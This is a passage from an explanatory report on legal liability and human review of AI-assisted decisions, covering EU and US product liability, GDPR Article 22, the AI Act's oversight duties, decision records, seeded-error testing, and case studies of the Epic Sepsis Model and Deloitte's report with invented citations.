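Under product liability, a patient can claim from a manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, although a substantial modification, which can include a software update, may bring them under the new one.

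The directive makes it easier for patients to prove what went wrong inside a complex system, which is their main difficulty. Once a patient presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose what it knows. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The court then presumes it unless the developer proves otherwise. The developer also remains liable even if someone else contributed to the harm. If defective software misreads a trace and the doctor fails to notice, the patient can claim the full amount from the developer, who may then try to recover part of it from the doctor or hospital under national law.

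But an incorrect reading doesn't by itself prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a developer discloses that its software misreads 4% of traces, and no such software does better, a court may find that a particular mistake was within what users should expect. A patient harmed by that mistake could then have no claim against either the developer or a doctor who took reasonable care.

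The directive also does little for clients of lawyers and accountants. It covers individuals' death, injury, and damage to personal property or data, but not a purely financial loss such as one from a lost lawsuit. It may not cover a chatbot's advice either, because it does not treat information as a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, a reader followed a newspaper's health tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong tip did not make the newspaper a defective product. Software misreading an electrocardiogram looks more like a software fault than wrong information, but courts will have to decide which of the two an LLM's incorrect written answer is.

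A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims involving AI easier. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and an AI's output. Its withdrawal matters less for decision support, because the preamble excluded cases in which the AI only advised a person who then decided. The Commission reasoned that people could trace such harm to a human decision as easily as if there had been no AI. The experiments on automation bias suggest otherwise, because a person's mistake may depend heavily on the advice.

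### Developers in the United States

An American patient faces more obstacles. Product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product, though some are becoming more willing to treat it as one. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed.

Many states also apply the learned intermediary rule to medical products. Under this rule, a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor does not have to warn the patient. A developer can argue that it told doctors about the software's errors and that they decided how to use it. This argument becomes stronger the more clearly the developer labels its product as advice for a professional to check, even if the professional has no practical way to check it.

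To prove that a design was faulty, patients in many states must show that a safer alternative was available. An expert may be able to point to the faulty line of code in a conventional program, but it is much harder to show which change to a model that learned from millions of examples would have prevented one wrong answer without causing others. Most states also limit product liability claims when the loss is only financial, as it usually is for a lawyer's client.

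Another obstacle is that federal approval of the highest-risk medical devices blocks most state claims about their safety, as the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Most AI devices reach the market through a less demanding review that usually doesn't block these claims. These obstacles give an injured patient good reason to sue the doctor or hospital first, which helps explain why the American Medical Association wants legislation to shift some of the liability.

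### Whether liability makes users check

Placing liability on the user makes most sense when the user can check the advice quickly and reliably, for example by looking up a cited case. Even then, the evidence that liability works is weak. Rodriguez (2026), a professor of legal writing, describes an "alarming rise" in invented authorities despite the sanctions in *Mata*. The rise doesn't prove that sanctions fail, because far more lawyers now use AI and the rise might have been even larger without sanctions.

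The penalties have often been small, though. In the American lawyers' cases with a monetary figure, the median was $3,000. Suppose it takes an hour to check the citations in a brief, and the hour is worth $300. A lawyer who thought only about the money would check only if skipping it carried more than a 10% chance of such a penalty:

$$\frac{\$300}{\$3{,}000} = 10\%$$

Most lawyers also fear for their reputation and licence, but the judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* doubted that fines and embarrassment were enough, so he removed the lawyers from the case. Some penalties are now much larger. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that opposing lawyers have started to claim the cost of exposing invented citations, and that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500. The chance to recover that cost gives opponents a reason to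 check citations too.

Courts also reduce penalties for people who admit mistakes quickly. In a 2026 case that Vaquill describes, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Such leniency discourages cover stories like the one that made *Cork v Smith* worse, but it doesn't encourage anyone to check before filing. Making supervisors liable can also help, because it gives them a reason to ask whether a junior colleague used AI and to open the source themselves.

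Liability works less well when the professional can't detect the error. The threat of a claim won't help a doctor recognise that a risk score is wrong if they can't see the data behind it. It may make them avoid a tool that would help most patients, or accept every warning, which Bernstein and colleagues' results would give them reason to do. Holding the doctor liable also lets the hospital and developer leave the fault in place. A court can judge whether the professional could have detected the error by asking how long a proper check would have taken and whether they had what they needed to make it. The solicitor in *Cork v Smith* needed only a few minutes on a free government website, but only the hospital or developer could have run the tests that would reveal the error in the risk score.

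## What the law requires of human review

A negligence claim comes after someone has suffered harm, but other laws apply while an organisation is still deciding, and many of them require a person to review the AI's recommendation. These laws differ in what the reviewer must know, be able to do and be free to refuse. None of the rules below sets a minimum time for the review.

### Why organisations add nominal reviewers

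Lawmakers have reasons other than accuracy to treat a decision differently when a person makes it. A person can listen to an explanation, notice that a case is unusual and answer questions afterwards. Some laws therefore restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone. This gives organisations a reason to add a person to the process, even if that person contributes nothing to the decision.

Shorter reviews can save a lot of money. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year and pays reviewers €40 an hour. Confirming each result in five seconds would cost about €5,600 a year, while spending ten minutes on each application would cost about €667,000. If the law counted both as human decisions, the lender would have little reason to pay for the longer review.

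In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation can't escape the rules on automated decisions by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts after software flagged suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not shown that they played much more than a symbolic role, partly because it had not explained how qualified they were. An organisation that relies on human review may therefore have to prove that the review was real.

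Human review can become nominal without anyone intending it. Spatola cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich's argument that the legal line between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort decisions that a person formally controls. A bank may sincerely believe that its staff decide on loans when they almost always follow the automated score.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

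Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One example in the GDPR is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

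Article 22 does not apply if a human meaningfully reviews the decision before it is made. Without such a review, the person affected by the decision can usually ask for one afterwards.

The article doesn't list what the reviewer must know. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's institutions, has a more specific checklist for them, and a company could use it to test its own arrangements. According to *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, the checklist covers training with realistic scenarios, awareness of automation bias, and the authority to override, suspend or disregard the output. DLA Piper adds that frequent interventions may mean the system is unsuitable, and that reviewers shouldn't become a permanent workaround for it.

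#### The SCHUFA ruling

A lender refused a German woman a loan after getting her credit score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it outlined its method but called the details a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since it only supplied scores to lenders.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that when SCHUFA, a German credit agency, produced a credit score, this was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The EU court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the lender, which couldn't give one because SCHUFA alone knew how the score worked.

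The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between two organisations. It also puts the duty to explain on the party that has the information. But the court didn't define how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply. A lender that refuses 95% of applicants with poor scores probably relies on them enough, while one that refuses 60% after reading their bank statements may not. An agency can't easily know how each customer uses its scores, so it would have to ask them or limit that use in its contracts.

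#### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. One part would rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

The proposed changes to Article 22 are not yet law, and the existing article applies until the institutions agree on a text. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed an early compromise among member states that appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating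 stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations could begin once the European Parliament had settled its own position.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act gives organisations less reason to add a nominal reviewer, because its rules for high-risk systems apply even when a person makes the final decision. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and eligibility for welfare benefits. A developer can claim an exemption for a system that doesn't materially influence decisions, but not if the system profiles people, as credit-scoring systems do.

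The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer to design and supply a high-risk system so that reviewers can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output and notice when something goes wrong. Reviewers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system. Identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features is an especially sensitive use, so two competent people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

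The article also names automation bias and requires that reviewers be enabled to "remain aware" of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this requirement puts too much weight on the developer and on awareness, since system design and conditions at work can both cause the bias. They suggest that the technical standards for the Act should draw on research into how people work with AI. The experiments support their concern. The students in Lyell and colleagues' study knew that alerts could be wrong, but most still made errors when the alerts were wrong.

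Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. If an organisation has reason to think that a system presents a serious risk, it must stop using the system and inform the developer and the authorities. Article 26 explicitly covers two of the conditions for a real check, competence and authority, and Article 14 covers part of the access to evidence. Neither explicitly requires that reviewers have enough time. A regulator could treat time as part of "support", but Article 26 also leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources.

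Article 4 covers training in AI more generally, and applies to all AI systems. It originally required organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to help staff develop it, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The EU relaxed the duty because it considered it a burden, particularly on smaller companies. The change probably matters less for high-risk systems, because Article 26 still requires competent and trained reviewers.

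#### The dates after the omnibus

The AI part of the omnibus became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26 but postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 4, in its weaker form | 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses such as credit scoring and welfare | 2 December 2027 |
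| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| High-risk duties for other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The last row could matter for a long time, because a developer that lawfully sells one copy of a credit-scoring system before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A bank that uses the model could also avoid the duties in Article 26, but it would still have to comply with the GDPR. For regulated products, the Commission can also limit some requirements, including Article 14, where other EU product rules give equivalent protection.

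Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU only gave itself more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. People who want stronger review have a different reason to be disappointed, because most of the duties that would require it are still at least a year away.

### The United Kingdom's test of meaningful involvement

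Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act puts into statute a test that EU regulators had set out in guidelines. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. A credit officer who mostly repeats a score therefore risks failing it, even though the SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind British courts.

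The Act also made automated decisions easier to justify. An organisation no longer needs consent, a contract or a specific law for most of them, though stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This weakens the ban but also reduces the incentive to present automated decisions as human ones, because a lender that can lawfully automate a decision gains less from hiring someone to sign it.

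The Act does not define what a reviewer must know or how long a review should take. Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. They could use this power to rule out approvals given in seconds, or to accept weak review where full review would be expensive.

### Warnings to judges in Wisconsin

In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a judge's use of COMPAS, commercial software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting and received six years in prison. COMPAS had rated him high-risk. He argued that he couldn't challenge the score because its maker kept the calculation secret.

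The court upheld the sentence, noting that Loomis could check the information that went into the score and that the judge had other reasons for imposing it. But it ruled that judges may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must explain what other factors support the sentence.

Any report that gives a judge a COMPAS score must include written warnings that the calculation is secret, that nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies had raised doubts about whether it rated minority defendants as riskier than they were, and that such tools need constant monitoring. The judge must also know that COMPAS was not designed for sentencing.

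These warnings give judges reasons to doubt the score but no way to work out how far off it may be. If a minority defendant's score implies a 60% risk, a judge who reads that the tool may overstate the risk for minority defendants can't tell whether the true figure is 55% or 30%. The ruling permits the judge to ignore the score, but any adjustment would be little more than a guess. A local validation study with error rates for each group would be far more useful than a longer list of warnings.

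### California's rule for health insurers

California takes a more direct approach in health insurance. Under its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a physician or other licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue may do so. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

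The law sets strong requirements for what the reviewer must know and read. It covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer would gain little from arguing that its system isn't AI, as Cigna did about PxDx. A doctor who signed denials in batches without opening the files, as former Cigna employees described, couldn't have considered each patient's history. But the law doesn't protect a reviewer whose manager discourages approvals, and it doesn't apply to the many employers' health plans that federal law exempts from state insurance rules.

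Other states have concentrated on government. Spatola notes that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are developing rules for public agencies, including inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and human review.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that a person keep the final say, and some required the person's involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that all of these approaches rely on people to recognise when an algorithm is wrong and correct it, which research suggests they can't do well.

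Green also argues that such policies do harm as well as failing to help, because a human reviewer makes flawed algorithms seem safe and so easier for agencies to adopt. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. In *Loomis*, for example, the court listed serious doubts about COMPAS but still allowed judges to see its scores, on the understanding that they would use them with care.

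Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. The AI Act contains only a weak version of this proposal. Public bodies and some private users must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights and describe their human oversight. They must send the results to a regulator, but they don't have to show that the oversight works or wait for approval.

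The experiments on wrong advice support part of Green's argument, but people's ability to catch errors varies a great deal with the task. A lawyer can reliably discover that a cited case doesn't exist, for example, so the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong. Green's proposal doesn't depend on that claim, because if oversight works in some places and fails in others, an agency should still have to find out whether it works for its own decisions.

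A harder problem is that if officials make poor decisions without an algorithm, a long approval process lets those decisions continue while the agency gathers evidence. The agency could reduce this harm by running the algorithm on past cases first, or by starting with a small trial.

### Reasons for review besides accuracy

Green mostly judges reviewers by whether they correct errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price pointed out that a person can have other roles in a decision, such as giving reasons for it, protecting the dignity of the people affected, and being someone they can hold accountable. A reviewer who never made welfare decisions more accurate might still be worth having if claimants could explain themselves to that person and get an answer.

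Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offered a more philosophical reason in 2019. They argued that in a democracy, those who judge others should be open to being judged in the same way. A judge could stand trial and a benefits officer could lose a job, but neither can happen to software. On this view, a decision's legitimacy depends partly on who makes it, even if a machine would have reached the same result.

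This is a good reply to the idea that review is pointless unless it raises accuracy, but it doesn't justify nominal review. Someone who approves a refusal in five seconds hasn't listened to the applicant and can't give reasons beyond the score.

Research on fair procedures also gives Green's worry some support. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, some students could comment on a work target only after the experimenter had set it. They still rated the procedure as fairer than did students who couldn't comment. People value being heard, but an organisation could exploit this by offering hearings that never change anything. A claimant's sense of being treated fairly is therefore weak evidence that the review was real. The success rate of appeals is better evidence, as is whether the reasons given address what the claimant said.

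### One refused loan

Suppose a self-employed translator applies to a bank for a €10,000 loan. A credit agency's software estimates her risk of default at 12%, and the bank's system recommends refusing anyone above 8%. A loan officer makes the final decision, and how the law applies depends heavily on what that officer does.

| | The officer confirms the refusal in seconds | The officer reads the file and is free to approve the loan |
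|---|---|---|
| GDPR | An automated decision by the bank, and probably by the agency too | Not an automated decision by the bank, nor by the agency unless the bank still relies strongly on the score |
| UK law | An automated decision, allowed without consent if it uses no sensitive data | Outside the rules on automated decisions |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably a breach of Article 26, unless the system is old enough to be exempt | The bank must still tell her about the AI and assess its effect on people's rights |

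American federal law instead requires the lender to give the translator specific reasons for the refusal, but doesn't require a person to review the decision.

The officer can't check whether the 12% score is right, but can check the data used to produce it. The agency may have recorded someone else's debt under the applicant's name, or the software may have treated two slow months as a loss of income when she has a signed contract for the next year. To act on such facts, the officer needs to know which data influenced the score, see the documents, and be able to approve the loan without being penalized if the applicant later defaults.

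The bank may not have the staff to do this for everyone. If it refuses 200 applicants a week and a proper review takes 30 minutes, reviewing every refusal takes 100 hours a week. It could instead admit that the refusals are automated and review them properly on request. If 10% of refused applicants ask, that takes 10 hours. Many people with good grounds never complain, so the bank could spend another 10 hours reviewing 20 refusals chosen at random from the rest.

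This would cost a fifth as much as reviewing everyone, and would probably do more for applicants than 200 signatures. In Britain it would be lawful if the bank used no sensitive data and provided the required safeguards. In the EU, the bank would need the applicant's explicit consent, a law that authorises the decision, or a convincing argument that automation is necessary for the contract. That argument is hard to make when a loan officer could make the same decision, so the proposed change to Article 22 matters to lenders.

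Green's test would apply to either arrangement. Before relying on its officers, the bank could give them past applications with known mistakes in the data and count how many of the mistakes they find. If they find few even with 30 minutes and all the documents, the bank should correct the data before the software uses it, because a longer review at the end won't protect the translator.

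## Recording, testing and investigating decisions in use

Suppose the translator complains three months after the bank refused her loan. By then the loan officer has handled 2,000 other applications and can't remember hers. The bank can explain the refusal, or discover that it was a mistake, only if it kept a record at the time.

### What a decision record must hold

The table shows the minimum for the doctor and the electrocardiogram.

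| Item | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The person's view before the advice | "No atrial fibrillation", 10.02 am | Whether the advice changed the doctor's mind |
| The output and the software version | "Atrial fibrillation", version 4.1 | Whether the software was wrong, and which other patients to check |
| The evidence the person opened | Today's trace for 40 seconds, last year's trace not at all | Whether the doctor could have seen the mistake |
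| The final decision and its reasons | Blood thinner, "irregular beats throughout" | Whether the reasons fit this patient's trace |

Without the first item, nobody can calculate RAIR and RSR, or tell whether the doctor would have made the same mistake alone.

The record has to contain the output itself, because asking the AI again may produce a different answer. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026), in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, cite a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times at a setting meant to remove randomness, gave 80 different outputs. The record also needs to identify the version of each document used as evidence or include a saved copy, because a link is useless once someone has overwritten the document. If the software couldn't calculate a value, the record should mark it as missing, not as zero, which a later reader would take for a real measurement. Ozturk and Aydiner also point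 out that a complete and unaltered record can describe a wrong answer. They work for the organisation that develops their system and have not yet tested whether its records let people recover the evidence later.

### Evidence that only the vendor has

In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot says that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A bank may buy its software from one company, which rents a model from a second and runs it on the servers of a third. The bank's logs often show what went into the AI service and what came out, but they may omit the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved and the thresholds it applied. Vendors also update models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

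A buyer can ask for most of this in the contract. The vendor can agree to print a version number on every output, give notice of updates, and keep its logs for as long as a customer can complain. It can also agree to rerun a disputed case on the old version within, say, ten working days, and to get the same promises from its own suppliers. A small clinic may not have the bargaining power to get these terms, but it can keep 200 past cases with known answers and run them through the software every month. If the software's answers change more than they usually do between runs, the system has probably changed, even if the vendor didn't announce it.

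### The costs of keeping records

Recording takes time away from checking. The reviewer described earlier, who has 2.8 minutes per output, would use more than a third of that time to write a one-minute note. The software can record versions, times and opened files automatically, so the reviewer only has to enter a first view and a short reason.

Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) note in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* that audit logs improve accountability but create privacy risks. The logs hold patients' data and show how long each employee looked at each file. An organisation can limit who sees the logs and delete them once the period for complaints has passed.

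People who expect a lawyer to read their notes may also write them defensively, with entries such as "Output reviewed and considered" that protect the writer but give an investigator no information. An AI can now write better-sounding reasons after the event, as it did for the second letter in *Cork v Smith*. Locking the entry when the reviewer decides makes this harder, and so does asking for one specific piece of evidence instead of a general justification.

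### Why override rates mislead

Many organisations watch how often reviewers override the AI. Suppose 4% of the advice is wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and never overturns a right output will override 2.4% of cases. So will a reviewer who picks 2.4% of cases at random. For 1,000 outputs, the results are:

| | Catches 60% of errors | Overrides at random |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 24 | 24 |
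| Errors caught | 24 | 1 |
| Right outputs overturned | 0 | 23 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 16 | 62 |

A manager who saw only the first row would rate the two reviewers equally, although the second makes the AI's decisions worse.

The Epic Sepsis Model, the hospital warning system discussed earlier, is a real example. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023, partly because of fatigue and workload. In an earlier study at another hospital, about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff could have acknowledged 13% of alerts by responding only to false alarms, so the similar figures don't show that they were picking out the real cases.

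A manager can learn more by having an independent expert re-examine a sample of decisions, including ones where the reviewer accepted the advice. But the good reviewer's 976 acceptances contain only 16 errors, so a sample of 100 would include one or two, which is too few to measure a reviewer's skill.

### Seeded errors

An organisation can plant errors so that it has more of them to measure. Airports have done this for more than twenty years with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was artificial, and the screener can examine the real bag. The airport learns how many threats its screeners catch, and the screeners get immediate feedback, which few people who review AI output get.

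Suppose a hospital or bank places 30 known errors among its AI's outputs and a reviewer catches 18. The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 75%. If 4% of the AI's real outputs are wrong, the share of decisions that stay wrong is

$$4\% \times (1 - 0.60) = 1.6\%$$

The interval puts the true figure between about 1.0% and 2.3%, or between 100 and 230 wrong decisions in every 10,000.

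This estimate assumes the reviewer never overturns a right output, which the organisation has to check separately. It also assumes the planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. If the reviewer catches 60% of crude planted errors but only 30% of the AI's real mistakes, 2.8% of decisions will still be wrong. The best source of realistic errors is the system's own past mistakes, as long as the reviewer hasn't seen them.

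Planting one error per 100 outputs keeps errors rare, as they are in real work. At that rate, a reviewer who checks 70 outputs a day would take about 43 working days to see 30 planted errors. Pooling several reviewers is faster, but it gives a result for the team as a whole, so it can't be used to identify which member needs help.

The main danger is that a planted error reaches a real person. Several safeguards reduce it:

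1. The organisation uses invented people or copies of closed cases, and never changes the output for someone who is waiting for a decision.
2. The software blocks every action on a planted case, so approving it can't trigger a prescription, payment or letter.
3. The reviewer learns that the case was a test as soon as they respond.
4. Someone outside the team counts the planted cases in and out each day, and stops the test if one is missing.
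5. The test pauses when urgent cases are waiting.

The block has to be automatic, because relying on a colleague to notice the planted error before it goes out would assume the ability the test is meant to measure.

Staff should know that the organisation plants errors, but not where. If managers punish people for missing them, reviewers may start rejecting anything doubtful, including correct advice. Planting errors works better in a queue of files than in a consultation, because a doctor with a patient in the room will recognise an invented case. Doctors can instead read past traces in a separate session, though people may try harder when they know it is a test.

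### The UK toolkit as a working procedure

Seeded errors test for problems that somebody has already thought of. Government Communications' *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) offers a procedure for finding others before they cause harm. The British government's communications staff wrote it while introducing Assist, a text-generating AI tool that has been used in more than 200 public organisations. They use "hidden" risks to mean the unintended results of ordinary behaviour. In one of their examples, an analyst in a hurry pastes AI-generated research into a briefing, and colleagues cite it before anyone discovers it is wrong.

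The procedure has five steps:

1. **Form a mixed group.** The Assist team included data scientists, behavioural scientists, trainers and human resources staff. A hospital would want a doctor who reads traces and someone who handles complaints.
2. **List what could go wrong.** The toolkit has questions in six categories: quality assurance, using the tool for unsuitable tasks, people's perceptions and emotions, workflow, ethics, and the loss of human contact or over-reliance on technology. The Assist team also interviewed users and read random samples of their anonymised prompts.
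3. **Rank the risks by likelihood and severity.** The team cut more than 100 possible risks to 33.
4. **Choose a measure and a remedy for each risk.** One team member takes charge of each category.
5. **Keep reviewing.** The team meets for 45 minutes every fortnight to discuss only risks. That would allow 82 seconds for each of the 33, so the meeting depends on members noticing what has changed in their own category.

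The toolkit is practical and notes that warnings alone change little. It compares disclaimers to "may contain nuts" labels, which people with allergies often miss. However, it includes no evidence that teams who follow it have fewer failures. Its three conditions for human review are expertise, time and authority, but a hospital could meet all three without giving the doctor the trace. The toolkit's examples of tracking data, such as login rates and staff surveys, don't show whether users catch mistakes. An organisation with high-stakes decisions should therefore add seeded errors in step 4.

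The toolkit's claim that 90% of judges' overrides of bail recommendations introduced more bias also looks wrong. The likely source is Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study, but its 90% was the share of judges whose overrides were less accurate than the algorithm.

### Investigating the Epic Sepsis Model

When something goes wrong, an investigator can trace the decision from the design of the software onwards and ask who could have caught the error at each point. For the Epic model, the first chance to catch the error came years before any alert.

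To train a model that predicts sepsis, a developer has to decide which past patients had it and when it began. Epic used billing codes to identify these patients and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who helped to test the model, explains that it learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The problem is that "clinicians miss sepsis". Epic could have found this by testing the model against a clinical definition. Its spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis has no universally accepted definition and that the one Epic now uses didn't exist when it developed the first model. But that definition appeared in 2016 and Epic released the model in 2018, so Epic had time to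 test against it.

Hospitals could have caught the problem next. Sánchez notes that hundreds of them deployed the model before any independent evaluation. Wong, Otles and colleagues' 2021 study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, needed only the records of 38,455 hospital stays. It measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63.

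Doctors and nurses had little chance of noticing how many alerts were false, because they see alerts one patient at a time and a few false alarms are normal for any warning system. Someone has to count the alerts across many patients to see the pattern. The model flagged 6,971 patients, of whom 843 had sepsis. Only 183 of those 843 had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment was late.

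A hospital's quality team could have discovered this by comparing the time of each alert with the time of the first antibiotic order. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that in two county emergency departments in 2023, the model caught 14.7% of cases, with a median warning of zero minutes. A later University of Michigan (2024) study concluded that the model couldn't separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment. The model's accuracy was 87% over the whole hospital stay but 53% before anyone had ordered a blood culture, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. The team could also track the number of alerts, because a sudden change may mean that the patients no longer resemble those the developer used. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*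 describes such a jump at the start of the pandemic.

A weak model can still help if staff respond well. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reported that emergency patients whose clinicians had access to its Epic warning system received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients given usual care. A local test should therefore measure what happens to patients as well as whether the alerts are right.

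Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems and found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, better than the original at every site. But when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, only 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to do this ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so one hospital can't safely copy another's. AUC also depends on what is counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 when each patient counts once and 0.62 when every prediction counts separately.

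In August 2025, four years after the critical study, more than 100 organisations still used the original. Liu (2026) points out in *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* that publishing the study did not oblige any named person at Epic or the hospitals to respond by a particular date.

### Investigating Deloitte's report

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check the computer system behind its penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported.

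According to a letter from Deloitte released by the Department of Finance (2025), the employment department had approved an AI tool for analysing computer code, but Deloitte's staff also used AI at the end of the project for two tasks that nobody had put to the department. They used it to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations, both of which looked like routine editing. The citations still needed checking again afterwards, because a language model can change what a citation refers to when completing it.

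| Who could have caught it | When | How |
|---|---|---|
| The staff who used the AI | Before the report went out | By comparing the finished citations with the source list they had entered |
| Deloitte's reviewers | Before the report went out | By looking up each source and the court judgment |
| The department | After it received the report | By looking up a random sample |
| Outside academics | After publication | By recognising that colleagues had never written the works |

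Deloitte's staff had the best opportunity to catch the errors, since they had both the original list and the AI's version. According to the letter, they had all been trained to check AI output against sources, and their review corrected some errors but not all. The department could have caught the rest with little effort. If one reference in ten was false, looking up 20 at random would have had an 88% chance of finding at least one of the false ones.

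The academic Christopher Rudge eventually noticed the errors, and a journalist contacted the department on 22 August, seven weeks after the date of the report. Rudge told Newsday that the invented quotation was worse than the false references because it meant "misstating the law to the Australian government". A quick search would not have caught another error. The report cited a real article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, in support of a design principle, but the journalist noted in the enquiry that the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

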